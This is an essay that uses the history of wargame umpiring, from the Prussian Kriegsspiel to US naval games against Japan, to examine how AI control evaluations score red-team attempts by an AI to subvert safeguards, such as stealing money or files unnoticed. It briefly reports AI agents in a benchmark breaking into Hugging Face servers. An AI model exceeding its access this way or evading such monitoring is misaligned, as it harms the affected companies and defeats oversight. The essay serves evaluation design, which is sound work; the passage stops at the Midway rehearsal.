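# Fixed rules and free judgement in red-team exercises for AI control: the evidence from wargaming

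## What a control exercise is and how its results are decided

An AI control evaluation tests whether the safeguards around an AI system hold when the AI works against them. Researchers in AI control start from the fact that developers cannot yet guarantee that a very capable AI will do what people intend. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), describes the field as an attempt to design and evaluate safety measures that survive deliberate subversion by the AI.

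A control evaluation assumes that a model intends harm and measures how far it succeeds, whereas the more familiar capability and propensity evaluations measure what a model can do and what it tends to do. *Control Evaluations*, a textbook chapter from the French AI safety centre CeSIA, expresses the result as the probability that a model trying its hardest to cause harm would succeed. A developer can then set a limit on the risk, such as a chance below 0.1% that data leaks over the whole time the model is in use.

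### Who plays, and what counts as winning

The testers cannot wait for a real saboteur, so they stage a contest in which a blue team runs the safeguards and a red team makes an AI play the enemy. *Next Steps for Control Safety Cases*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, takes the order of play from computer security, where firms hire people to act as attackers. The blue team first chooses its measures and writes them down. The red team then prompts or retrains an AI until it acts as a fully misaligned adversary. The exercise also needs a control group, which the military also calls the white cell, to run it, permit or refuse moves and announce results.

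Winning is harder to define in a control exercise than in chess. Checkmate is a win because chess players agree that it is, and nothing outside the game can prove them wrong. A red win in a control exercise represents a real AI doing damage inside a real organisation. Because the damage is not allowed to happen during the exercise, someone has to judge whether it would have happened.

Scorers can also disagree about what counts as a win for the defenders. Redwood Research's *The case for ensuring that powerful AIs are controlled* argues that evaluators should count catching the AI in the act as one, because people then know they have a serious misalignment problem and a shutdown becomes far more likely. That seems right, but the scorer must still decide whether a late catch counts. In an invented series of 100 runs, nothing bad happens in 80, blue catches the AI before it does harm in 8,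 the AI does its harm unnoticed in 7, and blue catches it an hour too late in 5. The AI's behaviour is the same however the runs are scored, but red's success rate is 12% if the last five go to red and 7% if they go to blue. CeSIA describes the aim as catching the AI before it causes a catastrophe, which would give them to red. If the harm takes weeks to unfold, though, an hour's delay may not matter, and a scorer could reasonably give them to blue.

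Someone has to decide how the exercise is scored, preferably before either team has a stake in the answer. Wargames have long had someone to do this. *Fundamentals of War Gaming* (McHugh, 1966), a textbook for students at the US Naval War College, gives the game's director the final word in disputes and the power to stop play once the game has served its purpose.

### Rigid, semi-rigid and free adjudication

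Wargamers use the word adjudication for deciding what a move achieves. The adjudicator is whoever or whatever decides: an umpire, a panel, a table of odds, a computer. Burns, DellaVolpe and colleagues, in *War Gamers' Handbook*, the Naval War College's guide for its own gaming staff, distinguish three styles. Under rigid adjudication, results follow from rules, data and procedures that the designers set beforehand. Under free adjudication, they follow from the adjudicator's professional judgement and experience. Semi-rigid adjudication begins like the rigid kind, but the lead adjudicator may modify or overrule the result. Chess is their example of the rigid style, and the judging of an art show their example of the free one. (Prussian officers invented both, the rigid style first.)

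The three definitions come from McHugh, who illustrates them with one torpedo attack. A submarine commander manoeuvres skilfully and fires at a destroyer. A free umpire admires the approach, perhaps because he once served in submarines, and rules a hit. A rigid umpire looks up the odds, finds an 80 per cent chance of a hit, and uses a die or another chance device to decide the result. If the result is a miss, a director using semi-rigid adjudication may let it stand. He may also overrule it, either because the commander did a good job or because the game will go better with the destroyer sunk. The first reason is at least a judgement about what good tactics would achieve at sea, while the second only serves the exercise. Readers of the results cannot tell which reason applied unless the director recorded it.

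The sources disagree about whether free or rigid umpiring is faster. McHugh wrote that free umpiring was quick and simple with experienced umpires, and that manual rigid umpiring was slow. Before the Second World War, three minutes of a naval battle often took more than thirty minutes to evaluate. Turnitsa (2016), in *Adjudication in Wargaming for Discovery*, writes that rigid adjudication is fast and free adjudication takes a lot of time and labour. Computers probably explain most of this disagreement. McHugh also reported that the college's electronic simulator calculated the damage about a second after a shot.

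Turnitsa's other points hold up better today. Free adjudication can deal with situations that a game's designers did not foresee. Umpires can also describe success or failure in more useful terms than a casualty count, but their opinions and biases affect the result. The ability to handle unforeseen situations matters a great deal in a control exercise, because a red team is there to find attacks that nobody foresaw.

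Rigid adjudication also needs data, which don't exist for some kinds of action. *War Gaming Research Forum Adjudication Approaches* (Burns, Berbrick and colleagues, 2022) summarises a meeting of about forty military and academic wargamers, who found physical combat relatively easy to adjudicate and the effects of intelligence-gathering much harder. They had no rules or tables for the influence of information campaigns on public opinion. Similarly, in a control exercise, a program can check whether a file left a server, but there is no table of the odds that a tired employee would have believed a message. McHugh describes a form of semi-rigid adjudication that fits such cases, in which staff use tables for some effects, such as those of nuclear weapons, and professional judgement for others, such as those of conventional ground fighting.

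A separate choice is whether the players help decide the result. In closed adjudication, the adjudicating team decides without them. In open adjudication, both sides are present and settle the result in something like a chaired discussion. Turnitsa lists open adjudication as a fourth style alongside the other three. The handbook by Burns and colleagues treats open versus closed as a second axis, which is more useful here because closed adjudication can rely on either fixed rules or an umpire's judgement. An AI judge that reads the logs after play is a closed adjudicator. If red and blue team members argue over whether an attack would have worked and then agree on an answer, the adjudication is open. Wargamers also use "open" and "closed" to describe how much information players have during a game. In an open game every player sees everything, while in a closed game each side knows only what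 it would know in reality.

### Automatic scores and AI judges

*Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026), a study from Monash University and the Long Game Project, matches the wargaming styles to the ways AI researchers grade their tests. A fixed scoring rule corresponds to rigid adjudication. Someone writes a check before play starts, such as whether a particular file left a particular machine, then a program applies it and nobody may overrule the result. This still involves judgement, because whoever writes the check has to decide beforehand what counts as harm. If red does harm that the check doesn't cover, it scores nothing.

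A rubric, which is a written list of grading criteria, binds an AI judge only as far as it determines the score. Suppose it tells the judge to consider how serious an attempt was and how well the AI hid it, and then to choose a number from one to ten. Two judges could follow it exactly and give a four and an eight. Because the judge chooses the score, Epstein places this common arrangement, with the rubric in the prompt, closest to free adjudication. To count as semi-rigid, the rubric would have to produce a score by itself, which the judge could then adjust within set bounds and with a stated reason. Burns and colleagues put no such bounds on their lead adjudicator, so Epstein's version is stricter.

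AI judges weaken one of the old objections to the free style, because they do most of the labour that Turnitsa counted against it. A developer can afford thousands of their rulings, but the objection about opinion and bias still applies.

### Reproducibility and realism

Reproducibility is how far a repeat gives the same result. The repeat may be a second run of the whole exercise, or only a second ruling on the same move. Free judgement can be more reproducible than rigid adjudication, as McHugh's torpedo example shows. If the rigid umpire rules on that shot twice, rolling each time, the two rulings agree with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%. The umpire who favours submarines gives the same ruling every time.

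The rigid umpire keeps the odds constant. Over a hundred such shots he will award about eighty hits, and the admirer will award a hundred. Designers who also want identical results can remove chance from the rule. In Turnitsa's example, a naval gun fires 100 rounds, each with a one-in-four chance of a hit, and the table gives 25 hits. Designers can instead keep the dice roll fixed from one ruling to the next, as Epstein did, so that any change in the outcome must come from the adjudicator. The noise floor is the share of results that change when the same adjudicator rules again on the same moves. In Epstein's trial it was 3 to 6 per cent for AI judges who adjusted a rule-book figure and 14 to 16 per cent for the same judges ruling freely. But the trial used a dice-based exercise, and Epstein has yet to show that rubric grading behaves the same way.

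Realism is how closely the moves and results match what a real adversary could do and achieve. The submarine enthusiast's rulings are perfectly reproducible but, if the 80 per cent figure is sound, wrong for about one shot in five. An exercise can also get the results right and the moves wrong, if it has accurate odds for every attack on its list but the list omits the one a real adversary would choose.

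The second kind of error, leaving out a possible attack, can lower the measured danger but never raise it, because a red team that picks its best attack from a shorter list cannot do better than one that picks from the full list. Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a survey of research priorities in AI safety, makes the more general point that the worst behaviour found in an AI assessment is only a lower bound on the harm the model could do, and that laboratory results carry over poorly to real settings. A control group can also make the opposite error by allowing the red team something that no actual AI could manage, which makes the measured danger too high.

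Professional wargamers can tolerate some of this. Burns and colleagues report that Pete Pellegrino, a speaker at the 2022 forum, warned that people who concentrate on the adjudicated output rather than the players' decisions are focusing on the wrong thing. People running a control evaluation can tolerate less, because its main product is an estimate of how often the attack succeeds, and every ruling directly affects that estimate.

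### Four things that "rules-bound" can mean

McHugh defined a war game as a simulation that follows "predetermined rules, data, and procedures", and a few pages later listed free umpiring as one way to run one. The two are consistent because a game can have strict rules about who moves when but no rules about what a move achieves. *Wargame Pathologies* (2004), from the US naval research organisation CNA, likewise lists scenario, models, and rules and procedures as separate items among the ten parts of a wargame. For control exercises, it helps to separate four kinds of rule.

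In an invented exercise, an AI does the bookkeeping for a firm. Red plays the AI and wins if it gets money out of the firm between Monday and Friday without blue noticing.

| Kind of rule | Tight | Loose |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on moves | Red acts only through the bookkeeping software, twenty times a day | Red may try anything |
| Fixed scenario | Every run has the same staff, invoices and events | The control group invents people and events as play goes on |
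| Fixed rules for outcomes | A table gives the odds of each action and a die decides | An umpire decides what each action achieves |
| Ban on changing rules during play | The rules stand until Friday evening | The control group may issue new rules every night |

Any row can be tight while the other three are loose. If only the limits on moves are tight, red gets twenty actions a day, but the control group makes up the firm as it goes along, an umpire decides outcomes, and the rules can change each morning. If only the scenario is fixed, red meets the same forty employees and the same invoices in every run but may approach them however it likes. An umpire still decides outcomes, and the rules can still change overnight. If only the rules for outcomes are fixed, a die roll settles everything red tries, and the outcome table has a catch-all line for unusual actions. The control group can still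 invent a new supplier on Tuesday night and bring in a different table on Wednesday. If only changes are banned, the staff publish half a page of rules on Monday, and nobody may alter it until the week is over. Under those rules, red may try anything, the control group may invent events, and an umpire decides outcomes.

Free play, in which each side chooses its own actions, falls under the first row. An exercise can have free play without free adjudication, and vice versa.

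Red may think of an attack that the designers did not anticipate, such as one that goes through a supplier instead of the software. Limits on moves can forbid it. A fixed scenario may not include a supplier. Fixed rules for outcomes may allow the move but give it the catch-all odds of one in twenty, when the true chance is closer to one in two. If changes are banned during the exercise, everyone may notice the gap on Tuesday and still be unable to fix it before Friday. All four cases appear on the score sheet as a failure by red. Singapore AISI recommends that evaluation reports document the environment, the task, the success criteria and the assumptions that link behaviour to risk. This would help a reader work out what happened, but the list does not include rule changes made partway through an exercise.

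Relaxing each kind of rule has its own drawback. Some limits on moves are meant to keep the exercise from doing real harm, because the AI in it, unlike a piece in a wargame, is a working system. In July 2026, AI agents running an OpenAI benchmark broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models; Epstein's test exercise is about that incident. *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) proposes a design in which human evaluators define permissions, safety conditions and decision rules, and automatic controls enforce them by blocking actions or stopping the test. The evaluators can relax selected safeguards inside the test area only because an outer boundary stays in force. A control group that drops a limit meant to prevent real harm, in order to make the exercise more realistic, puts other people's property at risk.

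Loosening the scenario makes runs hard to compare, since red may do better in one run only because the firm in it was easier to rob. Loosening the rules for outcomes makes results noisier and more dependent on the adjudicator's opinions. McHugh's director may also change the game during play by adding new units or making existing ones stronger or weaker. This can be good teaching in a training game, but in a test it allows the director to rescue a losing side.

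When an exercise has missed an attack, we need to ask which of the four kinds of rule hid it and what the staff would have lost by relaxing that rule, not just whether the rules were too strict.

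## The Prussian war game, 1824 to 1876

Prussian officers were the first to argue at length about whether an umpire should work from tables or from his own judgement. Their argument was about the Kriegsspiel ("war game"), which Georg von Reisswitz, a young lieutenant in the guard artillery, published in 1824 to train other officers. His father had built an earlier version for the king in 1812, with a large board of terrain squares. The son replaced the board with a topographical map and added dice. The chief of the general staff called the game a school for war. According to *Europe's Earliest Kriegsspiel?*, an article in the *British Journal for Military History*, the regiments first received rules and playing sets in the summer of 1824.

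### How the game of 1824 worked

Two teams of officers command imaginary forces on the same map. An umpire, often with assistants, gives each team its troops and an objective, such as driving the enemy out of a position. The umpire calls the teams into the room in turn and shows each one only what its commander could see from his post or has learned from reports (Heinemann 2024, *Kriegsspiel dice*). Players on the same team may not talk to each other, so they write dispatches, and the umpire delivers each one after the time a courier would need to cover the distance.

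Players also write orders to their troops, and the umpire moves the pieces as he thinks the troops would carry them out. They never need to learn the rules, as *The Prussian "Kriegsspiel"* (2019) points out, a page by researchers who stage the game with reconstructed materials. (They put the teams in separate rooms with a map each.)

Each turn covers two minutes of battle, and both sides act at once. A table gives the maximum distance troops can move in that time. A cavalry squadron can cover 400 paces (about 250 metres) over open ground, but only 250 paces through light forest and 100 uphill. Units that pass out of the enemy's sight come off the map, and the umpire has to remember where they are.

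Reisswitz gave every unit a number of points it could lose, depending on its type, size and formation. A half-battalion of line infantry, with 450 men, had 90 points, so each point stood for five men. A squadron of 90 riders had 60 points, so each point stood for one and a half riders. The umpire kept count of losses on a printed sheet, with a column of numbered dots for each type of unit and a pin for each unit in play.

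Suppose that a red and a blue half-battalion face each other in the open within musket range. (The unit values in this example are Reisswitz's, and the dice results are invented.) Line infantry fires with the first of the game's five special dice, which has losses for different ranges printed on its faces. The umpire rolls once for each side:

- In the first turn, blue's fire costs red 10 points. The umpire moves red's pin down ten dots, and red has lost 50 men. Red's fire costs blue 6 points, or 30 men. Both volleys fall in the same two minutes, so red still fires at full strength.
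- In the second turn, blue's fire costs red another 5 points. Red has now lost 15 points, a sixth of its men, and the umpire swaps its piece for a shorter one marked 5/6. The swap leaves a gap in the red line, and enemy troops can slip through it.
- If red's losses reach 45 points, half its strength, the umpire takes the piece off the map, because a half-battalion in that state had usually run away.

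For hand-to-hand fighting, the umpire could roll any of the five dice. He started from the ratio of numbers, with the first die for equal forces, which gave each side a 50% chance of winning, and the fifth for odds of four to one. He then moved up or down the series according to rules about the terrain, the situation and the types of unit. In Heinemann's example, a unit with a three-to-one advantage starts at the fourth die, but its situation moves it down three, so the umpire rolls the first. The loser fell back, retreated in disorder or fled.

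Heinemann also gives Reisswitz's reasons for using dice. Soldiers get frightened and misjudge distances, so the same volley does more damage on some occasions than on others. And if a situation always produced the same result, players would calculate the best approach and stop keeping reserves. The second reason applies to any exercise with a fixed scoring rule, including a control evaluation, because if a move always works, red only has to find it once. With dice, players can still look for the best odds, but they have to plan for failure.

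Reisswitz based the casualty figures on his dice on shooting-range tests published in 1813, and they were far too high. A group of officers began reworking them in 1826, tested the new rules in play, and published a supplement in 1828. In 1846 the Berlin war game society raised the effect of infantry fire again. An umpire with the 1824 dice and one with the 1846 tables could both follow their rules exactly and give different losses for the same volley. A rigid game's results are therefore reproducible only when umpires use the same edition, and their realism depends on the data behind the rules.

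### Judgement inside the rigid game

Reisswitz's game, which later writers called "rigid", was only partly so. The umpire used tables and dice to determine how many men a volley hit. But in the exchange of fire above, he had to judge for himself whether the half-battalions could see each other, what red's commander meant by an unclear order, and how much that commander could learn about the gap in his line. He could delay a dispatch for a turn or two, lose it, or hand it to the enemy if he thought the courier would have ridden into them. He also ruled on any situation the manual did not cover.

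Umpires used their own judgement even before the games had dice. Schuurman (2019) notes in *A Game of Contexts*, a history of the Prussian games, that the umpire of 1812, usually a senior officer, had some discretion in applying the rules and could forbid unrealistic moves.

Two umpires with the same tables, orders and dice rolls could still produce different battles. If one delivers a call for reserves at once and the other delays it by four minutes, the reserves may arrive too late in the second game. Control exercises have the same weakness when a program scores the result but a person decides how the simulated staff answer a message.

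An officer playing the game could give any order that he could put in writing and that his troops could physically carry out, but strict rules determined the damage.

### Meckel's complaints

For decades few officers took much interest in the war game. Schuurman retells a story in which the 24th Infantry Regiment, whose commander revered the king's gift almost as much as the regimental flag, stopped playing after a game ended in a drunken brawl. Interest returned with the wars of 1864 to 1871. Using a 1908 bibliography, Schuurman counts no German publications on war games in the 1850s, 11 in the 1860s and 31 in the 1870s. As games became more common, the army had trouble finding enough umpires.

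Jakob Meckel, a lieutenant who had fought in the war against France, set out what was wrong in books of 1873 and 1875. He had four complaints:

1. The rules tied the umpire's hands and kept him from using his expertise or passing on his views to the players.
2. Fixed rules could not do justice to the particular character of each fight.
3. Calculating losses in detail slowed the game down and hardly affected what the players decided.
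4. Few officers would make the effort to learn the rules, so uninterested or incapable umpires often ran the games.

His best-known example supports the second complaint. Three red platoons attack two well dug-in blue platoons across an open field and lose a third of their men on the way. The equivalent of two red platoons then meets two blue ones, and in the conventional game red has a good chance of winning. Meckel thought this absurd, because the attackers would have lost their nerve long before they lost a third of their men. A young officer who learned from such results would be badly surprised in a real battle.

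Meckel's example looks a little unfair given Heinemann's description of the dice, since the 1824 rules already allowed for terrain and situation. But Meckel also objected that the conventional game settled the whole attack in one calculation and skipped the stages in which it would really have failed, a problem that better modifiers would not have fixed.

He therefore proposed to settle the attack in stages. After each round the umpire assesses the men's physical state and morale, chooses the matching column of the results table, and rolls the die. As red's losses mount, the umpire might lower its chances from "medium" to "small" and then to "smallest". Meckel kept the dice and the loss tables because, for him, the die represented chance, including influences on morale that nobody could read off the map.

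Historians class Meckel's game as rigid, like Reisswitz's, but by the definitions used here it is closer to semi-rigid. The difference is that McHugh's director may overrule a result after seeing it, whereas Meckel's umpire uses his judgement before the roll, when he chooses the odds, and must then accept the result. He can still favour a side by setting generous odds. A control group that wants expert judgement without letting staff rescue a team after the result is known could copy this arrangement by having a judge write down a probability and a program draw the result.

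Meckel's remedy, which replaced one roll with several, dealt with his first two complaints but probably worsened the third, about the game's slowness. Schuurman finds it very hard to see how the extra rolls could have made the game faster.

### Verdy's free war game

In 1876 Julius von Verdy du Vernois, a general staff officer who later became minister of war, dropped the dice, the tables and the detailed rules, and let the umpire decide the result of each fight from the circumstances. He took the idea from staff rides, exercises in which officers rode over real ground and commanded imaginary troops. The umpire of a staff ride ruled as he saw fit but was supposed to give his reasons in the discussion afterwards.

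Schuurman, who cites Verdy's book page by page, writes that Verdy abandoned dice entirely. But according to the International Kriegsspiel Society's *Rules*, an overview by a club that still plays these games, Verdy's umpire could still set odds and roll an ordinary die.

Verdy freed the umpire from rules about what a move achieved but left most of the limits on moves in place. The teams still sat in separate rooms and sent written orders, and the umpire still gave each side a general situation and a mission, and measured with a ruler how far troops had marched. Verdy's book is a narrative of a single invented game, not a manual. Two detachments manoeuvre near Leipzig, and the book gives each of the umpire's decisions in detail, with comments on what the commanders should have done instead.

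Verdy claimed to have invented little. His own war game club had made similar changes nearly twenty years earlier, and a reviewer, Thilo von Trotha, wrote that the new game was essentially what players of the old one already did. An anonymous author in Zürich had published a free war game for militia officers as early as 1840. Meckel, who developed his own version at Verdy's request, observed that players had been "emancipating themselves from the rules" for decades. The printed manuals are therefore poor evidence of how umpires ruled. The written rules of a control exercise may also be poor evidence of how it was run if staff quietly overlook a rule that isn't working.

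### Realism, or just less work

The officers had mixed reasons for changing from rigid to free play, though histories often present the change as a victory of realism over pedantry. Of Meckel's four complaints, the first two concern realism as well as the umpire's freedom to teach, and the other two concern time and staff.

Verdy's reasons, as far as Schuurman and Heinemann report them, mostly concerned time and staff. Beginners got lost in the rules and loss tables, and he hoped a shorter method would attract comrades whom the tables had put off. Farrand Sayre, an American general who recommended the free game to his own army, argued that the rigid game had tried the Germans' patience and that Americans were less patient. Neither argument is evidence that an umpire's rulings came closer than the fixed rules to what would have happened in battle.

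The Naval Postgraduate School's *Distant History (including First Generation war games)* describes another complaint: as the game grew more competitive, many players began to use and abuse the rules to win instead of studying military problems. This is a complaint about realism, because a player who wins through a quirk in a table has learned nothing about war. Hiding the rules from players, as the game's design allowed, partly solves this without changing the tables. The International Kriegsspiel Society still advises players not to read the rules.

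Computers have since removed most of the work of applying fixed rules. The main argument against such rules that remains from the 1870s is Meckel's claim that a table leaves out the particulars of a situation, and Meckel himself thought an umpire could supply those while still using the table.

### What a free umpire has to be

Contemporaries saw at once that the main weakness of Verdy's game was its need for very good umpires, because the result now depended entirely on their judgement. Some writers thought the game would suit the general staff, but that ordinary regiments would do better with the rigid game.

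Verdy's reform abolished the tables and was supposed to ease a shortage of umpires. It would bring in any capable officers who were refusing to study the tables, but it would make things worse if the officers were not capable, because poor umpires would lose the tables' guidance. Meckel had complained about both kinds of officer.

Julius Naumann, who published a rigid game for regiments in 1877, added the problem of bias. He argued that players would see an umpire's personal rulings as partial, which could spoil the game even if the rulings were right. Dice helped because nobody could suspect them of bias. Many umpires also had little or no experience of combat, which weakened the case for trusting their judgement over a table. Wargamers still raise much the same objections to expert umpires. Verdy's requirement that the umpire explain his rulings partly answers these objections, because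 players can challenge a bad reason, but only after the game is over.

The rigid game only partly solves this problem. *Adjudication*, a set of notes for a wargaming course held in Canberra in 2020, argues that fixed values for a unit's strength move some judgement from the adjudicator to the game's designer. Reisswitz's inflated losses, for example, came from his own choice of data and affected every game played with his dice. But the figures were in print, so other officers could find and correct the mistake, which is much harder to do when an umpire privately overrates musket fire.

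### No side-by-side test

According to Schuurman, most later German war games were of the free kind, and other armies copied them. Heinemann disputes the stronger claim that the free game simply replaced the rigid one, and traces that claim to a 1908 polemic. The free game's popularity shows that officers liked it, but is weak evidence that it gave truer results, especially since it was so much less work.

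A direct comparison would have been easy to arrange. Two umpires could have taken the same map and written orders, for instance Meckel's three platoons against two, and one could have ruled with the tables and the other without. Repeating this with several umpires using each method would have shown how much their rulings varied. Neither Schuurman nor Heinemann mentions anyone who tried it. Someone may still have done so, since there has been very little systematic research on the Prussian game, as Henning (2021) points out in *"Game on!" A research project on the Prussian Kriegsspiel*.

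Victories in the field can't settle the question either. Prussia won its wars of 1866 and 1870–71 before Verdy published his book, so if war games helped, they were the rigid kind, or whatever mixture of rules and improvisation the clubs were really playing. The free game's best example is the German victory at Tannenberg in 1914. The German and Russian general staffs had both used free games to test a campaign in East Prussia much like the one that followed, and had drawn similar conclusions. Only the Germans acted on them, and some historians count this among the reasons they won. The agreement between the two staffs is mildly encouraging for free adjudication, but nobody ran the same campaign under rigid rules, which might have led to the same conclusions.

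## Naval war games before the Pacific War

American naval officers could compare their games with a real war, which the Prussians mostly could not. In the 1920s and 1930s, students at the US Naval War College in Newport, Rhode Island, played war games against Japan in most years, and by December 1941 all but one of the navy's admirals had been through the college. In *Winning a Future War*, Friedman (2018) argues that these games made an enormous and perhaps decisive contribution to victory in the Pacific. He wrote the book for the navy's own history office, so his conclusion calls for some caution, but he also describes the games' errors at length.

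### From a salvo to a damaged ship

Students commanded both fleets, usually from separate rooms, and communicated by written messages that arrived after a delay for coding and transmission. Play began on charts, and if the fleets met, the director could move the action to a game board, where each move represented three minutes of battle.

Admiral William Sims, who returned as the college's president in 1919, wanted the games' results to rest on data about real ships. Under him the rule book grew from about 20 small pages to more than 100 larger ones. Its core was a set of fire-effect tables, drawn up by the staff in 1922 and revised in 1931. The unit of damage was one penetrating hit by a 14-inch shell, and each ship had a "life" measured in these hits. In the 1923 rules, a large aircraft carrier had a life of 12. Clash of Arms' *Staying Power* traces the idea of a ship's life to a paper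 that Captain J. V. Chase wrote in March 1921.

Suppose a blue battleship with a life of 15 hits comes under fire (the damage figures are invented). The umpire measures the range on the board with a marked stick. He then uses a table to look up the average damage the enemy's guns do to that ship at that range in three minutes, given their rate of fire, their share of hits and the thickness of the armour. The result is two hits, or 13% of the ship's life. The rules count damage in whole tenths, rounded down, so the ship is 10% damaged. A second identical move brings the total to four hits, or 27%, which counts as 20%. As in Reisswitz's game, damage takes effect at the end of each move, so the battleship fires back at its earlier strength during the move.

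Because the rules used average damage, they left out luck. Under them, the British battlecruiser *Hood* could not have blown up as she did in 1941, nor the *Arizona* at Pearl Harbor. The tables could also be too harsh. Off Guadalcanal in November 1942, the cruiser *San Francisco* survived many more hits than her rated life allowed, partly because the Japanese fired from so close that their shells struck well above the waterline. A table of averages may be a good guide to a hundred salvoes and still be no guide to the rare disaster, which a control evaluation most needs to estimate.

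The method was also slow. In the Hoover Institution's recorded discussion *Wargaming the Pacific* (2026), Jon Scott Logel of the college's gaming department says that at the height of the 1930s games, the staff needed 57 minutes to adjudicate three minutes of play. Students therefore had far longer to think than they would in a real battle, and their instructors repeatedly reminded them of this.

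### Who supplied the numbers

Sims soon used the tables for political purposes. The Washington naval treaty of 1922 was supposed to give the American and British fleets equal strength, but he announced that by the college's calculations the British would be stronger. The college had assumed far too high a muzzle velocity for the main British gun. With a more realistic figure, the American battle line came out stronger. In his book, Friedman treats this as an error in the data, but in the Hoover discussion he says that Sims cheated.

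In 1930 the college repeated the comparison and found the American fleet clearly superior. The result suited Admiral William Pratt, a former president of the college who had helped to negotiate a new treaty and was about to become head of the navy. The conclusion was correct, according to Friedman, but Rear Admiral Joseph Reeves found that the college had handled the data on the same British gun inconsistently. The people who filled in the tables could favour a side, even though the umpires who had to follow them could not.

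Honest errors were harder to avoid. In 1937 an officer in the navy's ordnance bureau objected that the Americans knew little about foreign ships beyond what was in published reference books. Observers could estimate the thickness of a ship's side armour but couldn't see its deck armour.

### Revising the rules every year

The staff revised the rules annually, using results from gunnery practice and full-scale fleet exercises and letters from specialists. Dive bombing, which entered the rules in 1929, shows how far the figures moved. The table below follows a 1,000-pound bomb that a dive bomber drops on a large carrier. The last column multiplies the chance of a hit by the damage. (The 1929 and 1931 chances assume that the pilot pulls out of his dive at 500 feet.)

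| Rules of | Chance of a hit | Damage per hit, in 14-inch hits | Average damage per bomb |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1929 | 80% | 2 | 1.6 |
| 1931 | 54% | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| 1933 | 40% | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| 1937 | 16% | 2.75 | 0.44 |

The same attack was therefore worth about a twelfth as much in 1931 as in 1929. Some of the changes had good evidence behind them. The 40% came from practice attacks between 1929 and 1933, in which dive bombers hit large targets 37.5% of the time. In 1936 the staff deducted another quarter for the confusion of battle, but this was a guess, since no one had flown such an attack against a fleet that was shooting back. Ernest King, then head of the navy's aeronautics bureau, wrote in 1935 that aircraft were the only naval weapon not really tested in war, so the rules reflected opinion as well as experience.

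A single number in the rules could strongly affect how small carriers compared with large ones. The early rules had torpedo bombers taking off at long intervals, so several small carriers could launch a strike sooner than one large carrier. The 1933 rules cut the interval to 15 seconds, which removed most of the small carriers' advantage. The change was a fair reflection of new practice at sea, but a navy that had used the earlier games to choose its carriers would have relied partly on the old takeoff interval.

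### What repeated play taught

The most important result came from a game that the American side won. Until 1933 the war plan called for the fleet to steam straight from Hawaii to the Philippines, and each year's longest game usually tested some version of it. In the 1933 game the fleet fought its way across and ended the game still stronger than the Japanese, but torpedoes had damaged most of its battleships. Captain Wilbur van Auken, who ran the college's research department, asked what would happen next. The damaged battleships had to keep pumping to stay afloat, and no dock in the southern Philippines could repair them. Once the pumps stopped, the ships would settle on the bottom, while the damaged Japanese ships would go home for repairs and come back.

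The college's president sent this analysis to the head of the navy. By 1935 the United States had a new plan, to advance across the Pacific island by island and build bases on the way. Friedman thinks the navy would probably not have accepted the change without the 1933 game. The surviving records do not prove this, however, and at least one army officer commented that the army had known all along that Manila would fall too soon.

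The torpedo damage came from the rules, but van Auken drew the conclusion, and the score alone would have supported the opposite one. A control evaluation can go wrong in a similar way if evaluators count a run as a win for blue because the AI failed to copy a file, without checking the state of the safeguards afterwards.

According to Logel, Van Auken's report also set out the games of 1928 to 1933 side by side, with the forces, the route across the Pacific, the scouting and the losses in each. The players and parts of the rules changed every year, so the games were not controlled repeats of one experiment. But the problem stayed the same, and heavy losses kept occurring whichever students were playing.

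The college knew almost nothing about Japanese tactics, and in free play the students on the Japanese side chose their own. They often chose risky night torpedo attacks, as the Japanese navy later did. Friedman points out that these American officers arrived at such attacks by commanding the weaker fleet, though historians have tended to attribute the Japanese navy's attacks to its military culture. A red team can find an adversary's likely moves without knowing much about the adversary, if the team has the same resources and the same problem to solve.

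### What the rule book could not contain

The American students found the right kind of attack, but they played it with the wrong torpedo. Japan had secretly developed the Type 93, a torpedo that burned its fuel with oxygen and could run more than 20 kilometres at nearly 50 knots. The standard American destroyer torpedo ran about a quarter as far at its top speed. Friedman says that the college knew it was ignorant about Japanese torpedoes, but it still had no figure to put in the rules. In the night battles off the Solomon Islands in 1942 and 1943, Japanese torpedoes hit American ships at distances that their commanders had thought safe. The navy's lack of night training and the games' poor simulation of night fighting made matters worse.

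The navy's codebreakers had some of the missing knowledge because they followed Japanese fleet exercises by radio, but they kept it so secret that apparently none of it reached the people writing the rules. The designers of a control exercise may have the same problem if a developer's security staff cannot tell them about a known weakness.

The college could add guesses about future weapons to its rules, and sometimes did, but those guesses could be wrong. It put a radio-controlled torpedo into a game in 1920. It also used poison gas in many other games, but gas played no part in the naval fighting of the Second World War.

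The rules of June 1941 included a more promising provision. By then the navy had begun to install radar, which most players were not supposed to know about. The rules mentioned "other (secret) means" of detecting aircraft and left the director to decide, on request, who had them. This small element of free adjudication in a rigid rule book covered a case that secrecy kept out of the written rules. However, Friedman finds no sign that radar affected the games. Players kept assuming that a carrier was probably finished once enemy aircraft found it, until radar-guided fighters disproved this during the war. Omitting a defence from a game, unlike omitting an attack, makes the measured danger too high.

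Admiral Chester Nimitz, who attended the college in the early 1920s and commanded the Pacific Fleet during the war, gave the best-known verdict on the games. He said that officers had played out the war with Japan in so many ways that nothing in it surprised them, "absolutely nothing except the kamikaze tactics". Logel points out that the familiar wording dates from 1962, when the college obtained it through correspondence with the retired admiral. It reads like a compliment to his old school, and the surviving games don't fully support it. None includes the air attack on Pearl Harbor, for example, though in one, submarines surprise the battle fleet at San Diego.

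The games did not include kamikaze attacks, to which the U.S. Naval Institute (1946) attributed the overwhelming majority of American naval losses in the Pacific between February and September 1945. The games had correctly shown that both sides would lose pilots at a very high rate, and the US Navy expanded its training accordingly. But nobody seems to have asked what Japan would do if it failed to replace its lost pilots. Americans played the Japanese side and, in Friedman's view, could not imagine a serious navy without a replacement programme.

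The games' gaps on the torpedo and the kamikaze had different causes. The students made the torpedo attack, but the tables undervalued it. No student tried mass suicide attacks, so a free umpire would have had nothing to rule on. Friedman doubts that including them would have changed the games much, because mass air attacks were already common in play and nobody knew how well the defences would cope with those either.

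### The rehearsal for Midway

In early May 1942 the staff of Japan's Combined Fleet rehearsed its next operations in a war game aboard the battleship *Yamato*. The first operation was to be the capture of Midway, an American-held atoll northwest of Hawaii. Rear Admiral Matome Ugaki, the fleet's chief of staff, presided. The usual account of what he did comes from *Midway: The Battle That Doomed Japan* (1951, in English 1955), by Mitsuo Fuchida and Masatake Okumiya. Fuchida had led the air group of the carrier *Akagi*, and Okumiya, a staff officer, served as an umpire in the game.

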